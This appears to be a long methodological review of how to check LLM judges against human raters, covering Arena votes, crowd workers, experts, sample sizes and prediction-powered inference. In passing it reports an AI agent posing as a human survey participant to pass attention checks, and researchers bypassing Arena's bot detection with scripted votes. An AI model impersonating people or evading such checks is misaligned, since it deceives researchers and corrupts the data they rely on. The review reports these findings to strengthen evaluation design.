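Two studies compared voters' judgments with those of more careful readers. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers requests that include images, used PhD students for this comparison.

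| Battles | Voter and expert | Two experts | GPT-4 and voter | GPT-4 and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Llama 2 13B | 73–78% | 90% | 76% | 79–81% |
| Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74–83% | 79% | 76% | 76–79% |
| With images, ties left out | 72% | 77% | – | – |

Chiang and colleagues think the voters' lower agreement comes mostly from mistakes and overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than with the voters, so relying only on voters would have made it look like a slightly worse judge.

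### Which models Arena shows

The best-known criticism of Arena's sampling is about which models it shows rather than who votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles among 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, as the paper discloses. The researchers estimate that Google's and OpenAI's models received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. They also found that Arena let developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

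Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this improves visitors' experience. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%). Together they come to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Arena said that every developer could test models privately under a policy public since March 2024. It also said that the advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank as new votes arrived. That figure is plausible if the versions are equally good, since the luckiest of 50 would then lead the average by about 2.25 standard errors, implying a standard error of about 5 points. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions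 at once, to label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

That calculation leaves out what developers learn from the tests. A company that tries 27 versions can pick the one whose style voters like, which Arena regards as a benefit. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an LLM judge scores that benchmark, rather than humans. The result may reflect the judge's preferences as well as the voters'.

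Arena's battles over-represent a few developers' styles, so a judge's average length bias on those battles would depend partly on how often Arena showed the wordier models. Researchers can avoid this by choosing their own pairs or reweighting Arena's.

### Voters become harder to please

Raters' standards can also change during a study. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

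New voters alone don't explain this. The researchers could follow 24,508 voters for at least a month, identifying them by network address, which is imperfect. Among these voters, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language and difficulty of the requests, although the log doesn't include the requests themselves. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

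An unchanged judge that rejects both answers 17% of the time would look 1.5 points too harsh against the 2023 votes and 6.3 points too lenient against the 2024 votes. Studies that ask people whether an answer is acceptable should therefore collect human and LLM verdicts over the same period and repeat some fixed pairs throughout. Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs, and correcting for it cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Questions about which answer is better need this correction much less.

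### Crowd workers and trained annotators

Crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk let researchers choose whom they recruit. Most workers take part for the money, so researchers rely on screening. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 an hour and required them to have at least 500 approved tasks, an approval rate above 90% and a score of at least 90 on an English test.

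Trained annotators do this work regularly. The ten who worked on *TRACER* (2026), a project on simulating chatbot users, had about a year's experience and earned 50 yuan (roughly $7) an hour. Training can cost more than the labels. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), new annotators needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy.

For tasks with right answers, such as describing a video accurately or finding factual errors, training brings raters closer to those answers. Training raters to agree on preferences is riskier, because they may learn the taste of whoever wrote the guidelines. If the guidelines favour brief answers, an LLM judge that rates long answers as highly as the public does will appear biased towards length.

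Trained raters still have personal habits, such as how often they call a pair a tie. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could choose either answer or "neutral". Annotators' rates of choosing "neutral" for helpfulness and for harmlessness correlated at 0.73. Only ten people did both tasks, so the figure is imprecise, but it is a good reason to give each rater a mix of every kind of pair. Otherwise, one indecisive rater could make a whole category appear to have many ties.

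### Experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of experts with lay people. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each judged 25 pairs of answers in their own field, for a $75 gift card. Ten Prolific workers per field, paid $12 an hour, judged the same pairs. GPT-4 was the LLM judge, with and without an instruction to act as an expert.

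| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay raters | 76% | 76% |

The experts' explanations suggest why they disagreed with GPT-4. They objected to misleading or harmful advice that GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while one psychologist praised a short answer because too much information might worry the reader. Comparing GPT-4 with these experts may therefore reveal a length bias that a comparison with lay raters would not.

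The table's figures for GPT-4 may rest on a small sample. Each is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if the researchers compared one verdict per pair on 25 pairs. If so, the gap between lay raters and experts is only four pairs in dietetics and five in mental health, and neither gap is statistically significant by itself. The paper reports a highly significant difference, which would make sense only if all 250 votes in each group were independent.

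The result is also the opposite of Arena's, where GPT-4 agreed slightly more with experts than with voters. On general requests, the experts' main advantage may be that they read carefully, which an LLM judge can also do. Dietitians also know things that the 2024 version of GPT-4 may not have known, though current judges probably know more of them.

Later projects have collected expert votes on a larger scale. *SciArena* (2025), which evaluates answers about scientific literature, began with 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers, and gathered 20,832 votes. Expert raters can also be inexpensive. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, paid undergraduates $5 an hour and doctoral students $15.

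Expert or careful raters can still disagree. The computer scientists who ranked research reports for Hwang and colleagues agreed on only 55% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students unlimited time to compare the reasoning, style and other qualities of answers to open questions. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

### Samples with known demographics

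Researchers studying public preferences also need to know who their raters are. Three large datasets record this: PRISM, collected in late 2023 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*); Prolific's later HUMAINE (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*); and Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

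| | PRISM | HUMAINE | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 23,404 | 3,603 |
| Where from | Born in 75 countries | UK and US | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Hourly pay | £9 | £9 | $28–90 |
| Size | 8,011 conversations | 119,890 verdicts on five questions | 233,319 comparisons |
| Ten or more raters on the same prompt | No | No | 2,582 prompts |

PRISM showed that rankings depend on who votes. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena. That difference may come from the topics rather than the people, because PRISM asked for conversations about values and controversies while Arena gets more coding and practical tasks. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. PRISM also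 told the models to keep answers to 50 words, so the data are of little use for studying length bias.

In HUMAINE, model rankings varied more with raters' age than with their ethnicity or politics. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those over 55. Each group supplied a similar number of comparisons, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age stood out. But many of the 28 models were statistically indistinguishable, and among those a small change in win rate can shift a model several places. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and benefits if researchers want representative samples.

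Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match the census. If people over 55 make up 10% of the raters but 35% of the population, each of their votes counts 3.5 times. Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses, though. A 60-year-old on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology than others of that age.

A developer may also care more about chatbot users than about the general public, and the makeup of that group is changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names had come to make up over half of ChatGPT's consumer use. A study should therefore define its target population before recruiting raters.

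Diverse raters can show their different preferences only if the answers they compare also differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but their votes can't show this if every answer is secular. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

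Community Alignment is the most useful of the three for checking a judge because at least ten people labelled each of its 2,582 shared prompts, whereas Arena lacks repeated votes. However, Community Alignment's answer sets are unusually varied, so they provide less evidence about near-equal pairs.

### What to ask

Raters give different verdicts when the question changes. HUMAINE's participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. The rankings also changed. Grok 3 came second on task performance and reasoning, but eighth on communication style.

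Raters who judge correctness need to be able to check the facts, while the person who made the request is usually the best judge of what would be useful. Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain. One answer gives a working method in a single sentence, and the other gives friendly, detailed steps that would set the stain permanently. People who don't know about stains may prefer the second answer and find it more useful, but someone who tests both methods will choose the first.

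Researchers should also ask people and the judge the same question. The MT-Bench judge prompt lists depth and level of detail among its criteria. Suppose people pick the longer answer 55% of the time when asked only which they prefer, and 65% when also asked to consider detail. A judge that follows the prompt and picks the longer answer 65% of the time has a 10-point bias relative to the first figure and none relative to the second. The plain preference question is the better standard if the labels will train a model for the public. Asking people both questions would show how much of the judge's bias comes from its prompt.

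### Pay, checks and blinding

Paying raters per item rewards speed. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater who reads for four minutes earns $7.50 an hour, and one who skims for a minute earns $30. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but many "hourly" rates on crowd platforms are a fixed sum per task based on its expected length. HUMAINE paid for each completed task, and the median task took 15 minutes, so at £9 an hour a comparison cost about £2.25. To stop people from rushing, the site required at least three messages before a verdict, and the median conversation had six turns.

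The video project paid raters bonuses for correct answers, which makes sense when a reviewer can establish what is correct. When raters are asked for their preferences, such bonuses would reward them for guessing what the reviewer likes.

Attention checks catch people who click at random. The Mechanical Turk study used 10% of its items as checks and accepted only workers who passed them all. In a preference study, a check could be a pair with an obvious winner. A random clicker has a 3% chance of passing five such checks, but a careful rater who gets 5% of checks wrong has a 23% chance of failing at least one. It is therefore better to allow one mistake, which still stops 81% of random clickers and keeps 98% of careful raters.

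Agreement with other raters is a poor filter because it removes people with minority tastes. Agreement with an LLM judge is worse because it removes the disagreements that the study is meant to measure. HUMAINE used GPT-4o mini to flag low-effort messages during the conversations, and dropped fewer than 1.6% of participants after three warnings. This is less of a problem because the model assessed participants' effort, not their verdicts.

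Hiding the models' names, as Arena and HUMAINE do, prevents votes based on reputation, but style can still reveal which model wrote an answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that recognised 91–100% of a chosen model's answers, but wrongly flagged 10–13% of other models' answers. Speed is another clue, because HUMAINE's participants watched the answers appear and could see which model was faster. A judge that reads the finished text can't see this, so if people prefer faster models, that preference will look like a difference in taste between people and the judge. Showing the finished answers together avoids the problem.

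### Raters who use AI

Careless raters do less harm than raters who ask a chatbot which answer is better. Suppose people pick the longer answer in 60% of pairs and an LLM judge picks it in 70%, a bias of 10 points. Suppose also that the people and the judge agree on 70% of pairs.

| Human labels | Longer answer chosen | Measured bias (points) | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 60% | 10 | 70% |
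| 20% random | 58% | 12 | 66% |
| 20% copied from the judge | 62% | 8 | 76% |

Random labels move the measured human preference rate towards 50%. If researchers know from repeated pairs or attention checks that a fifth of the labels are random, they can correct for this by dividing the measured difference from 50% by 0.8, so a difference of 8 points becomes 10. The correction also makes the margin of error 1.25 times as large, so the study needs about 1.56 (1.25²) times as many labels for the same precision.

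Copied labels shrink the measured bias by a fifth, and collecting more labels does not correct this. With 100,000 labels, the 95% interval would run from about 7.7 to 8.3 points and exclude the true value. Dividing by 0.8 would work here too, but only if researchers knew how many labels were copied, which is hard to find out because copied labels look like careful work. Copied labels also raise agreement with the judge, so the study would make the judge look both less biased and more accurate than it is.

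In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33–46% used a language model. The rate is probably lower for short comparisons, since choosing between two answers takes much less time than writing a summary. It may be high for long answers, because reading two reports can take most of an hour and pasting them into a chatbot takes seconds. AI use would also be harder to detect in a preference vote, which is a single click, than in a summary, where Veselovsky and colleagues could analyse the worker's text and keystrokes.

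Westwood showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that software can replace a survey participant. His AI agent completed surveys while posing as a person with a consistent background, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. This shows that such fraud is possible but doesn't show that it is common. However, models have improved since then, and the screening in the 2026 Mechanical Turk study (an approval record, an English test and attention checks) would probably not stop such an agent if it used an established account.

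Volunteers have less reason to cheat because nobody pays them, but a company might want to promote its own model. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 requests to Arena and vote on the answers, bypassing its bot detection. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the rankings.

### Safeguards against AI use

In a second study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model to write a summary when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Workers can still photograph the screen, and an agent that controls the browser can read the page directly.

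Recording how raters work makes cheating take more effort. In one study, researchers logged how annotators moved through each task, then had them watch a replay and explain their reasoning aloud. Someone who never read the answers would struggle to explain their choices. These reviews are too slow for every vote but practical for a random sample, and raters who know they may have to explain a choice have a reason to make it themselves. Written explanations are weaker evidence because a chatbot can write them.

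A study could also plant pairs on which the judge makes a mistake that people almost never make, such as preferring an answer that repeats its own list. A rater who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as the judge is probably copying its choices. These pairs should be left out of the bias estimate. The mistakes must also be blatant, because subtler ones would lead the study to remove honest raters who share the judge's taste, which would make the judge look more biased than it is.

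The strongest safeguard is to have some raters from the same pool label the same pairs under supervision. In the example above, supervised raters would agree with the judge 70% of the time and unsupervised raters 76%. If the unsupervised raters copied every label, they would agree 100% of the time, so a rise of 6 points out of a possible 30 implies that a fifth of their labels are copies. About 900 independent labels per group would usually be enough to detect this rise. Comparing how often each group picks the longer answer would take about eleven times as many labels, because those rates differ by only 2 points.

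The comparison should include several LLM judges, since raters may have used a different model from the one under test. Supervision may also change how people read. If supervised raters read more carefully and so agree more often with an accurate judge, the gap between the groups will shrink and some of the copying will go unnoticed. Giving both groups the same minimum reading time would reduce this risk.

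## How many human labels are needed and how to allocate them

An LLM judge costs so little to run that a study can treat the judge's rate of choosing, say, the longer answer as known. Nearly all the uncertainty about its bias then comes from the human rate, which the study has to estimate from a limited number of votes.

### One bias, then twenty-four

To detect a gap of size d between the two rates, a study needs this many independent votes:

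n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who choose the longer answer. The 1.96 sets the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d if there is one (80% power). With p near 50%, detecting a 5-point gap takes 784 votes and detecting a 2-point gap takes 4,900.

Measuring a bias takes more votes than detecting it. With 784 votes, the margin of error is 3.5 points either way, so when the measured bias is 5 points, the true bias could be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 9,600 votes. A non-significant result doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. Ruling out a bias of 5 points or more takes about 860 votes, even if the true bias is zero.

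Describing a judge's biases requires estimating many such gaps. A modest study might cover six features (perhaps length, formatting, citations, jargon, confident wording and flattery) in four domains, such as factual questions, advice, coding and creative writing. That makes 24 combinations, which need about 18,800 votes in total at 784 each.

### Votes from the same rater

The total of 18,800 assumes that votes are independent, but one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If raters' personal rates of choosing the longer answer have a standard deviation of 11 points, two votes by the same rater have a correlation of about 0.05. Survey statisticians allow for this with a multiplier, the design effect:

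design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of votes per rater and r is the correlation. With 50 comparisons per rater, the multiplier is 3.45, and the study needs about 65,000 votes from 1,300 people.

That figure applies only if all 50 of a rater's comparisons fall in the same cell. A rater who works across all 24 cells contributes about two votes to each, so the design effect within a cell is only 1.05, and the study needs about 19,800 votes from 400 people. Spreading each rater's work this way adds almost no effort and can reduce the number of votes needed by two-thirds. If the raters are experts who can each judge only one domain, the study needs about 25,700 votes.

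Answers from the same model also resemble each other. If only a few models wrote the answers, an apparent bias may reflect how those models write. The solution is to include more models rather than collect more votes.

### Interactions and multiple tests

Comparing two biases takes more votes than detecting one, because both estimates are uncertain. A study needs 1,568 votes in each of two cells to show that length bias is 5 points larger for advice than for factual questions. Showing the same difference within one cell, between answers with headings and answers without, takes 3,136 votes in that cell because the votes have to be split in half.

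With 24 independent tests at the 5% level, an unbiased judge has a 71% chance of failing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 24, which nearly doubles the votes needed per cell. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a less conservative method by Romano and Wolf that accounts for the correlation between tests.

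| Goal in all 24 cells | Votes per cell | Total, raters work across cells | Total, each rater in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point bias | 784 | 19,800 | 65,000 |
| The same, corrected for 24 tests | 1,537 | 38,900 | 127,000 |
| Detect a 5-point difference between domains | 1,568 | 39,700 | 130,000 |
| Detect a 5-point interaction between features | 3,136 | 79,300 | 260,000 |
| Detect a 2-point bias | 4,900 | 124,000 | 406,000 |

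LMArena's public release has more battles than most of these totals, but it lacks repeated votes, known raters and control over which features differ.

### What the votes would cost

The cost per vote depends mainly on answer length. *STATe-of-Thoughts*, which asked people to compare short arguments, paid $4 for a 12-question survey, or 33 cents a question. Annotators in an earlier study took seven minutes to choose between two long responses, which would cost $1.40 at the $12 an hour that Szymanski and colleagues paid lay raters. Hwang and colleagues' experts cost about $8 per verdict for research reports.

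| Answers | Cost per vote | 19,800 votes | 65,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short arguments | $0.33 | $6,600 | $22,000 |
| Long responses | $1.40 | $28,000 | $91,000 |
| Research reports, expert raters | $8 | $158,000 | $520,000 |

These figures leave out platform fees, training and supervision. Running a judge on 65,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $325 at Han and Kim's rate.

### More pairs or more votes per pair

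When estimating an average bias, a vote on a new pair improves precision more than another vote on an old one. Suppose people choose the longer answer 80% of the time on half of the pairs in a cell and 20% on the rest. With one vote per pair, 784 votes give a standard error of 1.8 points. With five votes on each of 157 pairs, the standard error is 2.8 points, because a smaller set of pairs is more likely to include too many of one kind. Reaching 1.8 points with five votes per pair would take about 1,900 votes.

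*STATe-of-Thoughts* went to the other extreme when validating its judge, collecting votes from 288 people on only 50 pairs. The pairs were divided about equally between small, medium and large gaps in the judge's scores. Each received around 60 votes, enough to tell a 55–45 split from a 75–25 one. But if pairs varied as much as in the example above, an average bias estimated from 50 of them would have a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many people voted.

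Some pairs still need votes from several people to distinguish a judge's errors from one voter's unusual taste. A reasonable compromise is to collect one vote on most pairs and five on a random tenth of them. This increases the number of votes by 40% and, across 24 cells, yields about 1,900 pairs with five votes each.

### Random and targeted samples

Oversampling close pairs gives a study more votes on them, but reweighting the votes to correct for each pair's chance of selection makes the overall average less precise. If close pairs are a tenth of all pairs but half of a sample of 784 votes, the study has 392 votes on close pairs instead of 78. Each vote on a close pair then gets a weight of 0.2 and each vote on a clear pair 1.8, so the overall average is only about as precise as one from 478 equally weighted votes.

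When the chance of selecting each response is unknown, a larger sample can make a biased estimate look more precise. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using the satisfaction scores in PRISM. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Adding labels narrowed the 95% intervals but did not remove the error, and the intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. Companies run this risk when they send human labellers only the conversations that a user has complained about or a filter has flagged.

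### Natural and rewritten pairs

Natural pairs differ on several features at once, so one vote can contribute to the estimates for all six. If the features were unrelated and every pair differed on all of them, 3,136 votes across four domains could replace 18,800 votes that each tested one feature. But longer answers tend to have more headings and citations. Isolating the effect of length takes twice as many votes if the other features explain half of the variation in length, and ten times as many if they explain 90%.

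Rewritten pairs avoid the overlap, but each set tests only one feature. Showing people the original and the rewrite side by side takes 784 votes per cell. Comparing both versions with a common opponent is closer to ordinary use but can take up to 3,136 votes, because it requires estimating the difference between two human rates. It makes sense to use natural pairs for the whole list of features and save the rewrites for confirming the few biases that matter most.

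These choices let researchers pick whichever analysis finds a bias, so before collecting votes they should register the features, cells, tie rule, exclusions, smallest gap of interest, and the judge's exact version and prompt. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the same human labels later used to measure its errors. The judge would fit those labels unusually well, and the study would underestimate its errors on other data.

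### Prediction-powered inference

So far, the judge's verdicts have served only to establish its own rate. They also partly predict how people will vote, so they can reduce the number of votes a study needs. Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, prediction-powered inference (PPI). It estimates the human rate as

θ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

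The first sum covers all N pairs, with fᵢ equal to 1 if the judge chose the longer answer and 0 if it didn't. The second sum covers only the n randomly chosen pairs that people voted on, and yᵢ is defined the same way for the human choice.

For example, a judge chooses the longer answer in 62% of 100,000 pairs. People vote on 800 of these pairs and choose the longer answer in 444 (55.5%), while the judge chooses it in 504 of the same 800 (63%). The correction is 55.5 − 63 = −7.5 points, so the estimated human rate for all 100,000 pairs is 62 − 7.5 = 54.5%. The judge's bias is the correction with the opposite sign, +7.5 points.

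If the judge and the voters disagreed on 120 of the 800 pairs, the standard error is about 1.35 points, compared with 1.76 from the votes alone. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 1,350 votes alone.

A poor judge makes plain PPI less precise than the human votes alone. If the judge and the human voters each choose the longer answer about half the time, this happens once they disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts. The weight is about 0.7 in this example and approaches zero for a useless judge. Kawano and colleagues compared the two methods for estimating a model's accuracy on 34 types of task. With a weak predictor, plain PPI raised the typical error from 0.082 to 0.106, while a version with a tuned weight kept it at 0.080.

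When judge verdicts are plentiful and optimally weighted, they reduce the number of human votes needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the votes.

| Judge's agreement with single votes | ρ² | Votes needed to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.09 | 713 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 588 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 400 |

The judges that Jahan and colleagues tested on long answers matched 68–69% of the recorded preferences, a rate that would save only about 14% of the votes.

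### Planning how many items people should judge

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses similar mathematics to plan a study in two stages. The judge first rates all N items, and people then rate a random share π of them. To match the precision of n* human ratings without a judge, the study must satisfy

N / n* = 1 + (1/π − 1)(1 − ρ²)

With a target of 200 ratings and a ρ² of 0.70, 2,000 judge ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed to 65, while 400 judge ratings reduce it to 93. Adding more judge ratings cannot reduce it below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.70).

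A ρ² of 0.70 is too optimistic for single preference votes. The judge would have to match about 92% of the votes, while even a judge that always matched the MT-Bench majority would match only about 89%, under the simple model used earlier. The estimate of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, which could get it wrong. If the true value were 0.50 rather than 0.70, Kim's 65 human and 2,000 judge ratings would be worth 126 human ratings instead of 200.

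Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. In one example, the judge rates 500 items of each of two kinds, with a ρ² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The best design uses 33 human ratings for the first kind and 61 for the second, a total of 94. Sampling both at the same rate would take about 101. The saving never exceeded 12.9% in Kim's comparisons. The rule is designed for estimating the overall average, so a study of bias structure also needs enough human ratings in cells where the judge usually does well.

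Arawjo built PPI into nine standard significance tests in the free software package evalstats. Arawjo advises, based on simulations, using a judge with PPI only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where each human label is worth about 1.5 labels without the judge, and abandoning it below 0.2. With two balanced labels, those thresholds correspond to agreement of about 82% and 72%, so many judges would fall short when compared with single human votes. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. Thirty labels make the correction reasonably stable, but they would leave a standard error of about 9 points in one of the 24 cells.

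One of Arawjo's demonstrations used real grades for 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six judges agreed well with human graders (weighted kappa 0.66) but showed a highly significant difference between topics, while the full set of human grades showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). In 300 repetitions with different random labels, it gave a false alarm 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

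### Why the savings are limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge's marks are no more often correct than the model's answers, any such correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. This is because ρ² can't exceed 0.5 in that case. The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, that people check a random sample, and that the corrected estimate is unbiased.

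If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge rejects 20, including all ten wrong ones, the judge marks 90 answers correctly. But half of its rejections are false alarms, and ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human labels, is only 0.44. Combined with many judge labels, each human label then gives as much precision as 1.8 human labels would alone.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to four. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found gains above twofold only when strong judges assessed a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped a little. Sampling separately within groups of questions rarely raised the gain above twofold for the strongest models.

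The theorem's condition usually fails in a study of length bias. The share of votes for the longer answer takes the place of the model's accuracy. That share is perhaps 55%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. But to halve the number of human labels needed, a judge would have to match more than 85% of individual votes, and votes are usually too noisy for a judge to match that many.

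### Correcting within cells

Opposite biases can cancel in a corrected average, just as they can in an agreement rate. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer 15 percentage points too often on requests for advice and 15 points too rarely on factual questions. If the two types are equally common, the overall correction is zero. To find these biases, researchers have to apply the correction within each cell, where they have far fewer votes.

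Kawano and colleagues address this shortage with a technique from official statistics, small area estimation. It moves each cell's estimate towards a prediction based on the other cells:

smoothed estimate = γ × cell's own estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

The weight γ is V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true biases around their predicted values and E is the squared standard error of the cell's own estimate. If true biases typically differ from the predictions by 3 points and a cell's standard error is 5 points, γ is 0.26. A cell with a measured bias of 12 points and a predicted bias of 4 would then have a smoothed estimate of 6.1 points.

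In their PRISM test, Kawano and colleagues divided 68,371 satisfaction scores into 63 cells, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. They sampled about 108 scores per cell. The judge, GPT-5 nano, correlated at only 0.40 with individual scores but at 0.93 with the cell averages. Correcting with the judge alone reduced the typical error only from 2.5 to 2.4 points on the 100-point scale. Smoothing, together with information such as response length, reduced it to 1.5.

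Smoothing is suitable when researchers want good estimates for most cells. It is risky when they are looking for the one cell where a judge behaves unusually, because it pulls that cell's estimate towards the others. Researchers who smooth their results should publish the original estimates too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative for pass-or-fail verdicts. It models how often the judge accepts bad outputs and rejects good ones, and an extension lets both rates differ between kinds of output.

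### Arena's AutoEval

Arena uses human votes to train its reward model rather than to correct an existing judge. AutoEval, the ranking system built on that model and announced in July 2026, has each new model answer real requests that another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that the new model's answer wins. A ranking takes less than an hour.

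The reward model beat three prompted judges, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, by 8–10%. If that is a relative gain and a prompted judge matched 65% of votes, the reward model would match about 71%, and ρ² would rise from 0.09 to 0.18. Using its predictions would still save less than a fifth of the votes in a bias study.

Ranking models is easier because errors on single votes can average out, which helps to explain AutoEval's rank correlation of over 0.98 with live scores. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. The live votes could not separate models within 5 points of each other, so they gave no reliable answer to test AutoEval against. On Arena's scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a 5-point lead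 is a win rate of only 50.7%. Detecting that lead would take about 38,000 direct votes between the two models.

The reward model probably inherits its voters' biases, since it is trained to predict their votes. If voters favor answers with irrelevant citations, as they seemed to in Search Arena, a model that predicts their votes well will too. Comparing the model with the voters might then show no bias at all. Its high correlation with live scores can't rule out inherited bias, because those scores contain the same preferences. Arena's announcement reports no test for inherited bias.

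One useful test would compare how often the reward model and the voters choose the longer answer on votes left out of training. Another would use fact-checked pairs to see whether the reward model prefers a well-cited wrong answer to a plain correct one. Arena could also use the reward model's predictions in the PPI formula and correct them with a random sample of fresh votes, so that new errors would show up within each kind of request.

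### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026 Google published advice on auditing LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises teams to run the judge repeatedly on the same output to see whether its scores are stable, and to compare it with human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement. Google also recommends using several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models scoring the same output.

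This would catch an erratic judge or one that approves nearly everything. It could easily miss a length bias, which can be stable across runs, barely affect kappa and appear in both models. Lagonsin's account gives no number of human labels and no breakdown by feature or domain.

Google suggests that agreement between models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. How well this works depends on how independent the models are. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Human labels may help more than a better voting rule. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that a majority vote reduced the largest error from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting any output that at least four of 14 judges flagged cut it to 2.8%,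 and a statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human annotation reduced it to 1.2%.

### How long the results last

When the judge changes, the old bias estimates are out of date, but researchers can reuse the human votes. Running the new judge on the same pairs costs a few hundred dollars. Researchers can measure the change in bias without the votes, because the human rate is the same for both judges and cancels out. If the old judge chose the longer answer in 62% of pairs and the new one does so in 58%, its bias is 4 points lower, whatever people prefer. They need the votes to tell whether the change brought the judge closer to the human rate.

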